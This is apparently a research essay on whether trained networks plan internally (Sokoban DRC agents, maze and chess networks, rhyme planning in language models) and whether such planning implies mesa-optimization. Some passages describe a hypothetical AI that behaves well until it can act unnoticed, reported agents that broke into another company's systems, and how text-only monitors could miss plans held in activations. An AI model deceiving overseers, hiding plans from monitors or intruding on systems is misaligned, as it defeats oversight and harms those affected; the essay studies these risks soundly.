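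The researchers then inspected 128 channels about halfway through the network and found 11 that tracked the cheese's location. To test these channels, they replaced their activations with activations from another maze. The network's preferred action at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely, though not entirely, through what they encode about the cheese's location.

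Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value at a chosen location. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese, though the edit worked less well for locations far from the usual path to the top right corner. Across 13×13 mazes, the moves leading directly to the chosen square had an average probability of 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must contain other mechanisms for finding it.

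The Sokoban work lacks this kind of intervention, but the intervention has the limitation described earlier for edits to targets. Changing the cheese's location in the network's representation is similar to moving the cheese. It shows that the destination can be changed without retraining, but not that the network stores a replaceable rule such as "go to cheese". In another experiment, the researchers computed the difference between the network's activations for a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to seek the cheese, but often had the same effect as preventing the network from detecting it. Adding the difference didn't make the agent seek the cheese more.

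The evidence for several competing goals is more relevant to the Sokoban dispute. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goals are redundant, distributed and context-dependent. A search for a single mesa-objective could fail in such a network even if the agent sometimes competently pursued a wrong destination.

### What deceptive alignment would require

A deceptively aligned system would behave well in training to protect a different objective. Researchers can compare Hubinger and colleagues' conditions for deceptive alignment with what is known about the DRC.

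| Requirement | What the Sokoban agent has |
|---|---|
| An objective that conflicts with the base objective | The only proposed difference is that route selection ignores length, and this may be an imperfect method. |
| A model of the base objective and of how training selects for it | The network receives only the board as input. The 75 channels that researchers could label mark routes, next moves and objects. |
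| An objective that extends beyond the current episode and across parameter updates | The known plans reach about 50 moves ahead within one level. Researchers have found no representation of future levels. |
| An expectation that the threat of modification will end | Nothing on the board indicates whether training is still under way. |

The 21 unlabelled channels leave some uncertainty about what the network represents, but it is very unlikely to model its own training because it receives no relevant input. The agent also has no apparent reason to hide anything. Pacing at the start of a level gives it extra computation that helps it solve the level and earn reward, even though the pacing might look like strategic delay.

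Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that writes software and has learned in training to pursue the goal of getting people to approve its code. From reading the internet, it learns that it is a neural network trained by gradient descent and that researchers monitor it and could shut it down. It then behaves well until it can act without being noticed. The crucial difference from the DRC is knowledge of its own situation, which even a better Sokoban planner couldn't acquire from the board. Finding planning in the DRC therefore does little to change the probability of deceptive alignment. Researchers also can't use the DRC to test one proposed defence, searching a model's internal computation for knowledge that its behaviour is not what people intended.

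## Testing whether the result depends on the game and the network

The fifth claim is that training would produce the same kind of planner in systems broader and more capable than a Sokoban player. The main reason to doubt it is the artifact reading, according to which the DRC plans because its network suits Sokoban unusually well.

### What the planning might depend on

Several features of Sokoban favour a planner. The agent sees the whole board at every step, so it never has to remember or guess what is out of sight. The effects of a move are local, and greedy play often makes a level unsolvable.

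The DRC fits such a game closely because its memory has the same layout as the board and its layers pass information between neighbouring squares, just as a route grows from one square to the next. A network whose memory was a plain list of numbers would first have to learn which numbers stood for neighbouring squares. Guez and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their LSTM without a board-shaped memory gained nothing from thinking steps.

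The agents also trained on 900,000 levels, and the main replication ran for two billion steps, or about 2,200 per level. If an attempt takes 30 moves, that is more than 70 attempts at each level. Planning doesn't seem to need this much training, though. Bush and colleagues trained their main agent for an eighth as many steps, and they found signs of planning in two other agents after 100 million steps. All of these agents used the same 900,000 levels, so the comparison doesn't show whether planning would appear with less varied levels.

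The artifact reading can be the causal claim that the planning would disappear without these features. It can also be a claim about frequency, that researchers found a planner because they looked where one was likely to be. Experiments on other networks and games mainly test the causal claim.

### How researchers came to study this network

FAR.AI's *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* uses Sokoban because earlier researchers already agreed that the architecture it studies showed planning behaviour. That agreement partly reflects selection, because later researchers concentrated on the design that had done best in the comparison by Guez and colleagues. Studying a network chosen this way can show how planning works, but not how common it is.

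The FAR.AI team checked four more networks that they had trained from different random starting points. They labelled the channels automatically by AUC, which measures how well a channel's activation separates squares where a given move will happen from squares where it won't. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the team required more than 0.95. Each new network had 28 to 36 channels that predicted box or agent movements, and all four had kernels that extend routes. The counts are rough because the automatic method reached an F1 of only 73.7% against the team's labels for the original network.

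Even for this exact setup, four successes out of four leave it uncertain what share of training runs produces such a planner. If that share is *p*, the chance that four new runs all produce one is *p*⁴. With *p* = 0.47 that chance is still about 5%, so these four networks alone can't rule out that only half of all runs would produce one. The agents that Bush and colleagues trained make such a low share less likely.

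### Other networks that play Sokoban

The DRC's repeated ticks are an obvious candidate for what makes planning possible. Bush and colleagues tested this with DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and one tick. It solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and five thinking steps let it solve a further 5.3% of medium levels. Probes could reliably decode planned box pushes only in layers 6 to 8 and the agent's own path only in layers 8 and 9, and they became more accurate with thinking steps. Edits also changed the agent's route, but they had to be four times as strong as the probe's weights.

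These results show that planning doesn't require extra ticks. Bush and colleagues also call DRC(9,1) a generic recurrent agent, which is harder to accept because its memory still has a cell for every square, and nine layers with one tick apply as many local updates per move as three layers with three ticks. The experiment removed only the reuse of the same weights within a move.

Bush and colleagues also examined DRC(1,9), which has one layer and nine ticks. Probes and edits worked on it too, but five thinking steps let it solve only 0.8% more medium levels. By contrast, the team at FAR.AI found that six thinking steps raised the success of DRC(1,1), the smallest version, on medium levels from 28.1% to 33.9%. That was a larger gain than DRC(3,3) made, from 76.6% to 81.3%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because DRC(1,1) had more unsolved levels to gain from. Still, the benefit from extra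 thinking steps is evidently a poor guide to how much a network plans internally.

A ResNet has no ticks and no memory between moves, so it must compute everything in one pass. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks of two convolutions each. Their probes for box pushes improved up to about layer 10 and their probes for the agent's path up to about layer 16, and each then got worse. The researchers suggest that the network first computes where to push the boxes and then how to walk. Its plan was complete by the tenth layer in two of four example levels and incomplete in the other two.

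The edits to the ResNet are harder to interpret. They worked best at the first layer, although the probes were more accurate at later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a rough plan in the first layer and refines it afterwards. But an edit at the first layer has the most layers left to spread through, so it might have a large effect even if the network had barely begun to plan. Bush and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

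If the evidence holds up, a network can plan in Sokoban without the DRC's recurrence, though it may plan less well. In the FAR.AI comparison, another ResNet nearly matched DRC(3,3) on ordinary levels (97.9% solved against 99.3%) but solved far fewer hard levels (26.2% against 42.8%). The ResNet that Bush and colleagues studied also keeps its activations in the shape of the board until after the last block. Every Sokoban network in which researchers have reported an internal plan therefore has board-shaped activations, the feature that seems to suit the game best.

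### Pac-Man and chess

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan to see whether planning depends on Sokoban. The agent moves through random 13×13 mazes, eating food and avoiding ghosts that use a search algorithm to chase it. After eating a power pill, it can eat the ghosts for 20 turns. As in Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board, but the ghosts move, so a long plan can quickly become useless.

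The researchers first probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square. This had worked in Sokoban, but here they found little. After some experimentation, they found that probes could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led from the agent to a pill or an edible ghost instead of covering the rest of the episode, and the agent changed large parts of them as it went. This looks like shorter-range, forward planning.

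The evidence is much weaker than in Sokoban. The researchers chose the 16-step concept after another had failed, and they report no edits to these plans. The next few moves in a maze corridor are also nearly forced, so part of the path is easy to predict without a plan. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that "whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment remains unanswered."

The early failure with Mini PacMan also shows how easily researchers could miss a plan. Du and Chung saw the same problem when they gave AI research systems a Sokoban agent that was known to plan. They attribute several systems' poor results partly to choosing unsuitable probing targets early on. Even the best teams failed to discover that the agent plans both forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Failing to find a plan in another network would therefore be weak evidence that the network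 doesn't plan, unless researchers had tried many possible representations.

Chess provides evidence from a larger network with a different design. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. It is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). The engine normally combines this network with a tree search, but the researchers studied the network alone, using a version that takes only the current position as input and so can't carry a plan over from earlier moves.

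Jenner and colleagues looked for the move the player would make after the opponent's reply. They found that activations on the square where this later move would end were unusually important for the network's choice of its first move. Some parts of the network passed information from that square back to the square where the first move would end. A simple probe also predicted the best later move with 92% accuracy. These results are good evidence that the network looks a few moves ahead on the puzzles tested.

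*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Jenner and colleagues selected tactical positions that the network solved and that are hard to judge without considering future moves. Applying the same criteria produced 23,601 positions. Because this sample favours look-ahead, the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. The 2025 paper also examined puzzles in which the network dropped a correct move it had favoured earlier in its computation, and concluded that learned habits about which moves are usually good can override look-ahead. Finding a working planning process inside a network is therefore not enough to predict its behaviour.

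The chess and Sokoban networks also learned differently. In a chess engine of this kind, the network that proposes moves learns by imitating a tree search, as MuZero's policy does. The chess result is therefore evidence that a transformer can plan internally, but weaker evidence that reward alone would teach it to plan.

Look-ahead in a single pass is still notable because it is hard to build by hand. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) asked a language model to write every weight of small networks from the rules of ten games, with no training. In two chess endgames, the networks succeeded at one-move tactics in 84.9% and 100% of cases. When they had to play out the endgame against strong opposition, success fell to 0.57% and 9.13%. With a search of two single moves added, the same evaluation beat the hand-built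 network in every game. Garrido Merchán attributes the failure to the difficulty of deriving a compact network, since a large enough one could store the right move for every position. Training on many games evidently gave Leela a better solution, at least for short tactics.

### An agent that can't see the whole world

All of these games show the agent the full board. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, dropped that condition and the board-shaped memory as well. Their game, ForageWorld, generates arenas of 96×96 squares and shows the agent only a 9×11 window around itself. The agent has to find cows and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Eating the cows in one place depletes them for a while, so the agent has to leave and come back later. At each step it earns

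*R* = 0.1 × (1 + *h* + *f* + *d* + *e*).

The four terms stand for health, food, drink and energy. Each is 1 when that resource is above half its maximum and −1 when it is below, so the agent's reward is at most 0.5 per step and each shortage lowers it by 0.2.

The agent's memory is a GRU, a recurrent unit similar to an LSTM, with 512 numbers and no spatial layout. In a new arena, agents first explored in widening loops, then returned to food patches by direct routes. They preferred patches where they had eaten less often and avoided those where they had met more predators. A network without memory did much worse. To see how far the memory reached, the researchers trained linear decoders to predict the agent's position a given number of steps in the past or future, using the first 75% of an episode for training and the rest for testing.

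This setting is much closer to the conditions in which a general agent would work, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues are right to call the behaviour "planning-like". An agent that knows its own position and that of a remembered place can return there without comparing future sequences of actions. A decoder might also predict the agent's future position from its current heading. Their framework includes decoding positions and removing parts of the network, but not editing a planned route to see whether the agent follows the new one.

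In some runs, the researchers supplemented reward with a second objective, which trained the network to output its position relative to its starting point. When they removed this objective, performance fell in large arenas but not in small ones. The objective doesn't specify where the agent should go, but it trains a skill the agent needs to navigate. The best performance in large arenas is therefore weaker evidence about what reward alone produces.

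The table compares these systems on the features that might explain the planning.

| System | Sees the whole board | Activations laid out like the board | Memory between moves | Evidence from edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) in Sokoban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong for box routes |
| DRC(9,1) in Sokoban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Positive, with stronger edits |
| ResNet in Sokoban | Yes | Yes | No | Positive but preliminary |
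| DRC(3,3) in Mini PacMan | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Leela's network in chess | Yes | Yes, one position per square | No | Positive on selected puzzles |
| GRU agent in ForageWorld | No | No | Yes | Not among the listed methods |

It now looks unlikely that planning needs the DRC's ticks or Sokoban's particular rules. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that planning needs activations laid out like the board and a view of the whole board. All the game-playing networks with evidence from edits have both features. For the one agent in the table with neither, the evidence of planning comes only from behaviour and decoding.

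This pattern may arise because board-shaped networks are better at learning to plan, or because researchers can more easily find plans in them. Bush and colleagues assume that the network stores information about a square at that square. They say this assumption is unlikely to hold for all agents, and give the example of simulated robots controlled by networks without a spatial layout. To find plans in such networks, researchers would have to probe a whole layer at once and guess which concepts the agent uses to plan. The existing experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations, so they don't settle the broader version of the artifact reading.

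### Planning a rhyme

Language models have no board and write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rhyming verse is a convenient test of planning because a writer who knows how a line will end can choose the earlier words to fit. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which the model represents the coming rhyme by the end of the first line, from backward planning, in which it generates the words in between to lead up to that rhyme.

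The idea comes from Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model. They reported that the model identified possible rhyming words at the line break, before writing the second line, and that editing its activations there could change how it wrote that line. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* points out that explanations of this kind apply only to the prompts studied, whereas an explanation based on a network's weights covers every input. Later researchers have therefore tried to determine how general the result is.

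*What's the plan?* reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a more qualified result for the Qwen-3 family. Editing the features that represent the rhyme changed the final word in the larger models (8 to 14 billion parameters). To test backward planning, the researchers took lines that a model had written under such an edit, removed the last word and asked the unedited model to finish them. Nearly 60% of the time, the unedited model supplied the original rhyme, so the edited model hadn't chosen words that led naturally to the new rhyme. That percentage is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used only examples in which the model had originally rhymed successfully.

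*Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026) tested smaller open models and found that they choose the rhyme only when they are about to write it. Across 444 pairs of rhymes and 8,640 composed lines, edits at the line break left the target rhyme at its lowest level, while the same edits redirected the rhyme when applied just before the final word. The paper suggests that planning at the line break may begin somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Haiku, which it estimates to be 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models tested. The results for Qwen-3 fit this suggestion, but the paper's own experiment included no model large enough to test it.

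Part of the disagreement may come from the tests using different criteria for planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where replacing the activations changes that rhyme. Taufeeque and colleagues used the same distinction for Sokoban. A small model could carry information about the rhyme at the line break because the first line ends there, and still choose the rhyming word only when it has to write it.

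The rhyme results weaken the idea that planning needs a board, at least for larger models, but rhyme plans are much less like Sokoban plans. The DRC stores the steps of a route, while a language model that settles on a rhyme stores how the next line will end. The Qwen-3 models, at least, didn't seem to work out the steps in between.

### Planning in activations and planning in text

Language models can also plan in writing, by listing options, trying one and correcting themselves in text that they can read as they continue. Bush and colleagues compare the DRC's revisions with those of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning that corrects itself in its written reasoning. The comparison is reasonable as far as training goes, since reward encouraged both systems to revise their plans. But researchers can read the text R1 writes directly, while they need probes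 to see any plan in the DRC.

Tests of problem-solving often mix the two. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four language models the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles on a 3×3 board until they are in order. It has 181,440 solvable positions, none more than 31 moves from the goal, so an ordinary search program solves it easily. The models had no code or other tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best on the 50 puzzles, solving 30% when the prompt included worked examples of a search and 8% when it gave only the rules and the answer format. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. These two models failed mostly by making illegal moves, which suggests that they lost track of the board.

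The researchers then supplied a list of legal moves at each step and asked for one move at a time, up to 50 moves. None of the models solved a puzzle. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models were also weak at choosing moves that led towards the goal. But the prompt contained the current board and the previous move with no record of a longer plan, so a model had to plan again before every move. A model that can plan a route once could still do badly at this.

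These failures count against the idea that capable language models had already acquired a general internal planner by 2025. They don't set a limit for current systems, since much stronger models have replaced all four. They also can't show how much planning happens in the activations, because a model such as GPT-5-Thinking can write out its reasoning before it answers. To test for hidden planning, researchers would have to stop the model from writing intermediate steps and then look for evidence of planning in its activations.

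Today's most capable agents visibly plan in text, which matters for judging risk. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation and coordinated through messages. The investigators could examine what the agents did and wrote, which is more direct evidence about dangerous conduct than a game-playing agent's plan for moving boxes.

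Such evidence doesn't settle whether those agents are mesa-optimizers. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* notes that modern agents appear to reason but that nobody has established whether they internally optimize for a goal. An agent's written plan might look much the same whether it is following a harmful instruction, imitating harmful behaviour or pursuing an objective of its own. But even before anyone identifies the mechanism, a developer deciding whether to deploy an agent can act on evidence that it breaks into other systems.

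The Sokoban results are more relevant to what a developer might miss by relying on written plans. The DRC produces no text, but it plans routes internally up to about 50 moves ahead and acts on them. If a capable agent could plan that far ahead in its activations, a monitor that read only its text could miss a harmful plan. The published evidence for language models covers much shorter plans, such as a rhyme at the end of the next line.

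## What carries over to networks trained to predict

Most of the evidence so far concerns networks that choose actions, but many AI systems begin as predictors, which output probabilities or forecasts. A language model, for example, first learns to predict the next token in text. Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safe by building it as a pure predictor, as in the Scientist AI proposal. A predictor could use the same kind of network as the DRC, so it might also learn to plan. Whether that would be dangerous depends on what training leads it to plan for.

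### What the network permits and what training rewards

A network's architecture limits which computations it can perform. The DRC's layers and memory let it extend a route over many ticks, store it between moves and have competing routes suppress one another. None of this depends on reward, so an engineer could keep the whole network and train it on recorded games to predict someone else's next move. Two networks already described learned from target answers rather than reward. FAR.AI's maze network learned from labelled paths, and Leela's learned to imitate a tree search.

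The training signal affects which of the possible computations the network learns. The DRC's actor-critic update followed the direction (*g* − *v*) ∇ log π(*a*), where *g* − *v* is the return beyond what the critic expected. For a predictor with the usual loss, −log *q*(*y*), the direction is

∇ log *q*(*y*),

where *y* is what came next in the data and *q*(*y*) is the probability the network gave it. The formulas look alike, but the agent's update depends on what its own action led to. The predictor's update makes a recorded event more likely whether the event was good or bad. If engineers collect all the data before training, nothing the predictor outputs can change them.

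Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, use a signal that combines reward with prediction. Suppose that someone has a question *X* and its answer *Y*, and wants plausible chains of reasoning *Z* that connect them. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each chain, called the posterior:

*p*(*Z* | *X*, *Y*) = *p*(*XZY*) / Σ *p*(*XZ*′*Y*),

where the sum covers every possible chain *Z*′. A language model can easily calculate the probability of one complete text, but not the sum. Hu and colleagues therefore fine-tune a copy of the model with a GFlowNet objective, a form of reinforcement learning that trains a sampler to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. They use *p*(*XZY*) as the reward. If only two chains were possible, with rewards of 3 and 1, the sampler should produce the better one 75% of the time, while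 an agent that maximized reward should always produce it.

Researchers call this amortized inference because training the network once replaces a long calculation for every question. *Proof Flow* (2024), which applies the method to formal proofs, describes it as moving the computation needed for sampling from run time into training.

A test in which a model had to produce random integers from 0 to 100 showed the difference between matching and maximizing. After training with PPO, a standard reward-maximizing method, the model produced mostly valid numbers but strongly favoured some of them. Every valid number earned the same reward, so maximizing reward didn't require the model to produce them equally often. GFlowNet training, the matching method, reduced the mismatch with a uniform distribution, measured by KL divergence, from 3.37 to less than 0.0001.

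In another test, a model solved sums using a calculator that accepted only two terms at a time, so the model had to break each problem into steps. It trained on sums of three or four numbers. On sums of five, GFlowNet training reached 40.7% accuracy, compared with 12.8% for supervised fine-tuning and 5.6% for PPO. The PPO model's outputs earned high rewards but weren't valid uses of the calculator. The language model's own probabilities were a poor measure of good reasoning, and PPO exploited their errors. GFlowNet training, which matches the whole distribution, seems more robust, although Hu and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

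Training by reward therefore doesn't always make a network pursue outcomes in the world. The reward in these experiments compares text with a fixed language model, so the text's effects on readers don't affect the reward. If the reward instead measured how many readers followed a piece of advice, the same algorithm would reinforce influential advice.

| Training signal | What training makes more likely | Do an output's real effects influence training? |
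|---|---|---|
| Reward from an environment | Actions that led to more reward than expected | Yes |
| Prediction loss on fixed data | Whatever came next in the data | No |
| Matching a posterior through reward | Each output in proportion to its reward | Only if the reward depends on those effects |

### Three ways a predictor could come to plan

A predictor might plan because it is modelling someone else who plans. To forecast a chess player's next move, it helps to work out which lines the player is probably considering. The plan is the player's, and the predictor uses it only to assign probabilities.

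A network trained to predict might also search for a better prediction. Given an unfamiliar sequence, it could compare several rules that may have produced it, or select which calculation to do first when it has time for only a few. This can involve genuine optimization, but the network is optimizing a hypothesis or a calculation.

Finally, a predictor might influence events so that its predictions come true. For example, a system that forecasts a bank's collapse could word its forecast so that customers withdraw their money. Only this case is agency over outcomes, because the predictor would be choosing outputs for their effects on the events it forecasts.

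### Predicting a Sokoban player

Consider a network that has to predict a Sokoban player's next move. The player stands diagonally above and to the left of a box. One corridor leads right and looks like the shorter way to the target, but a wall blocks its far end. Another corridor, which is open, leads down. The player must step right before pushing the box down, and step down before pushing it right.

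A predictor that can't tell which of two corridors is open might give the step into each a probability of 50%, for a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. A DRC-like predictor could extend routes along both corridors until the blocked route faded. If it then gave 95% to the step into the open corridor and a skilled player took that step, its loss would be only 0.05. The prediction loss therefore favors computing a plan, even though training never rewards solving a level.

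Now suppose that 20% of the players in the data are beginners who always try the blocked corridor, and that the network can't tell who is playing. Its best forecast is 80% for the step right and 20% for the step down, which has an average loss of 0.50. Giving 99% to the step right, which leads to a solution, would raise the average loss to 0.93. If earlier moves suggest that the player is a beginner, the best forecast gives the step down a higher probability than the step right, although it leads to failure. An agent trained by reward should step right in every case. Both networks could use the same routine for extending routes, but the agent would use it to solve the level and the predictor would use it to estimate what the player will do.

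In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained predictors on the moves of four kinds of Sokoban agent, including MuZero and DRC(3,3). The predictors learned from up to 50,000 recorded moves, and a forecast counted as correct only if it got all of the next five moves right. MuZero was much easier to predict when the predictor had information about its plan. Accuracy was 40% when the predictor received only the board and the current move, and 87% when it also received the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most. If errors on different moves were independent, these figures would correspond to about 83% and 97% per move.

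For the DRC, the researchers also ran a copy of the agent for five steps in a learned model of the game and gave the result to the predictor. This worked even better than giving a predictor MuZero's plan, although it lost more accuracy when the learned model was poor. The whole forecasting system contained a planning network, while the predictor itself was trained only on prediction loss. But the researchers supplied the planner, and the study didn't test whether any predictor had learned to plan by itself.

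The DRC results make it more plausible that a predictor would learn such a routine, since they show that a network of this kind can represent and revise routes. They are much weaker evidence about whether a predictor would steer the world, because that depends on whether it has a reason to choose outputs for their effects.

### Learning an optimizer in order to predict

The clearest evidence that prediction training can produce an internal optimizer comes from much simpler data than Sokoban games. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of number lists. In the simplest case, each list was a fixed linear function of the one before, plus noise:

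*s*ₜ₊₁ = *Ws*ₜ + noise.

Each sequence used a new random matrix *W*, so a network couldn't memorize one rule. It had to infer the rule from the earlier part of the sequence without changing its weights, an ability called in-context learning.

Their hypothesis was that the network fits a temporary model Φ by reducing its squared error on the sequence so far:

*L*(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖*s*ₖ₊₁ − Φ*s*ₖ‖².

In a toy version with single numbers, the sequence is 8, 4, 2. Starting from Φ = 0, the slope of *L* is −(8 × 4 + 4 × 2) = −40. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1/80 moves Φ to 0.5, so the prediction for the next number is 0.5 × 2 = 1. A simplified attention layer, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different positions, can get the same answer without computing Φ explicitly. It multiplies the current number by each earlier number and the one that came right after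 that earlier number, then adds the products and divides by 80: (2 × 8 × 4 + 2 × 4 × 2) / 80 = 1.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that a trained network with a single layer of this simplified attention did almost exactly one step of gradient descent. In a deeper network, they could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head with an expression that had only 16, and performance hardly changed. The evidence is less direct for standard transformers with three and seven layers. These transformers' errors closely matched those of an algorithm with the same number of steps, and probes predicted the next item more accurately from later layers. The researchers call the learned process a mesa-optimizer, but they describe their system as a toy model and say that more work is needed outside this controlled setting.

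Later research supports a narrower version of the result. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns a step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general the trained network won't use plain gradient descent. One reason, according to the textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is that if the training data usually vary more in some directions than others, a rule that rescales those directions can converge faster. The learned algorithm therefore reflects the training data.

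*Context Collapse* (2026) contrasts the gradient-descent account with another, in which transformers use approximate Bayesian inference to work out which hidden task produced the examples. Both accounts can be true. Von Oswald and colleagues show that, on their data, the fitted model is also the most probable one under the correct Bayesian assumptions.

Engineers have since built this kind of optimization into networks. *MesaNet* (2025) puts a layer that solves a regression inside a language model, and a hybrid version predicted text best on most of the paper's benchmarks. This suggests that fitting a temporary model helps predict language, but not that ordinary language models learn to do it. The MesaNet layer also isn't a mesa-optimizer, because programmers installed the optimizer.

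### Fitting a regression and pursuing a goal

One objection is that fitting a regression has little to do with the risk that Hubinger and colleagues described. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger defined a mesa-optimizer as "a model which is itself doing optimization", and a transformer that fits Φ meets that definition. It less clearly meets the stricter definition, which requires search and an explicitly represented objective. Its weights contain a procedure for adjusting Φ to reduce an error, but no separate component that researchers could identify as the objective. The DRC's route selection raises the same difficulty.

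The objection is strongest when applied to outcomes. The transformer's error depends only on items it has already received, which its outputs cannot change, so it can reduce that error only by fitting those items better. Even a perfect regression procedure is therefore no evidence of a tendency to influence future events. A Sokoban agent, by contrast, plans moves that will change the board.

But the experiment contains a small example of an internal objective that worked in training and went wrong elsewhere. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained transformers ordinary regression problems, written as an input, its answer, the next input, its answer, and so on. The networks had learned to treat each item as the cause of the next, so they also tried to predict each new input from the previous answer, although the two were unrelated. With *n* examples, this added *n* − 1 false pairs to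 the internal problem. The networks were still optimizing, but for a slightly wrong criterion, which made their predictions worse. Prediction error even rose briefly before it fell.

### The proposal to call it mesa-induction

A separate name for learned prediction procedures was proposed in a 2025 discussion on the shortform (brief notes) page of Abram Demski, who studies theories of rational agency. A commenter wrote that pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, already finds a mesa-optimizer that "does induction in context". The commenter was apparently Cole Wyeth, a computer science PhD student at the University of Waterloo. The comment announced a test at the ARENA training programme that May, and *LLM in-context learning as (approximating) Solomonoff induction* (Wyeth, 2025) reported on a project of this kind from the same programme.

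Solomonoff induction is an idealized prediction method that uses every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly. Wyeth's project took one week, and he describes the analysis as a little rushed, so the analysis can't establish how closely language models approximate Solomonoff induction.

In a reply, someone, probably Demski, hesitated to call in-context induction a mesa-optimizer and suggested distinguishing mesa-optimizers from "mere mesa-induction". They didn't find the results on language models planning ahead convincing evidence to the contrary, because such planning could still serve only to form accurate beliefs. The first commenter accepted the new term. He regarded induction as a restricted kind of optimization and hadn't meant to imply agency.

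They therefore disagreed more about words than about what language models do. The distinction is useful because the word "mesa-optimizer" can make a regression procedure sound like a system with plans for the world. The distinction also applies to the Sokoban predictor, whose planned routes would serve only to improve its forecasts.

The boundary isn't entirely sharp, as the reply acknowledged, because good reasoning in principle involves some agency, especially when time is short. A predictor with limited time has to choose which hypotheses to examine and which calculations to run. Those choices stay inside the network as long as it can only compute. If it could also run experiments, buy data or question people, its search for a better prediction would include actions that affect the world.

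### Evidence that predicting and acting conflict

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found evidence that prediction and action make conflicting demands on a model. If both required the same internal machinery, training a predictor might always bring it close to being an agent. They compared the base versions of the Llama 2 and OLMo language models with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to write responses that people prefer.

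The RLHF models were consistently worse than the base models at predicting text in nine collections, including conversations similar to those used to tune the RLHF models. They remained worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on these collections. However, the RLHF models were very confident on text they had generated themselves, giving their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models stayed well below 0.7.

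Li and colleagues suggest that RLHF models write from an "implicit blueprint". They generated 100 responses to each of 80 prompts and looked for repeated passages, which they call anchor spans. The most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in about 60% of an RLHF model's responses to the same prompt. The base models reused such passages much less, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used similarly varied language. Probes trained to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one also worked better on the activations of an RLHF model than on those of its base model.

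Repeated passages are weak evidence of planning, because a model that has learned stock phrases would also repeat itself. The probe result has a similar problem. Li and colleagues point out that RLHF models generate more predictable text, so later tokens are easier to predict from any information. They report no edits to test whether a stored blueprint controls the response.

Their theoretical argument is more general. To complete a long task, an agent has to make its own future actions fairly predictable so that later steps fit earlier ones, while a predictor has to preserve the uncertainty in its data. In the Sokoban example, an agent should commit to the open corridor, but the predictor must assign a 20% probability to the beginners' mistake. Li and colleagues argue that a network with fixed capacity can't be equally good at acting and predicting.

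This is plausible for a network that has to behave the same way in every context, but a larger network could learn when to predict and when to act. The experiments covered only two families of model, and current systems are much more capable. A newer paper, *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), measures the two skills separately at 710 decision points from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For prediction, it compares the probability a model gives to the true next observation with the probability it gives to a false one. For action, it measures which actions the model favours. A method like this could show whether training that improves one skill also changes the other.

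The results of Li and colleagues are evidence against the idea that a good predictor of text is already close to being a committed agent. But they also suggest that a fairly short period of reward training can change a predictor in ways that further prediction training doesn't easily reverse.

### How a predictor's planning could serve another purpose

A planning routine that a network learned in order to predict people could still become dangerous if something else used it, most directly through later reward training. A network that already predicts skilled Sokoban players can solve many levels by playing the moves it assigns high probability, which an untrained agent can't do. Reward training would then only have to favour skilled players' moves over beginners' moves, which is much easier than teaching a network to plan from scratch.

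The transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained are a modest example of how easily a learned routine can be reused. When the networks wrongly paired answers with new inputs, the researchers trained a single extra token to place between the examples and changed nothing else in the network, which considerably improved performance on the new task. Both tasks were regressions, so the example doesn't show that a routine for modelling people can be reused as easily for pursuing goals. Nobody appears to have tested this by training the DRC first to predict players and then to earn reward.

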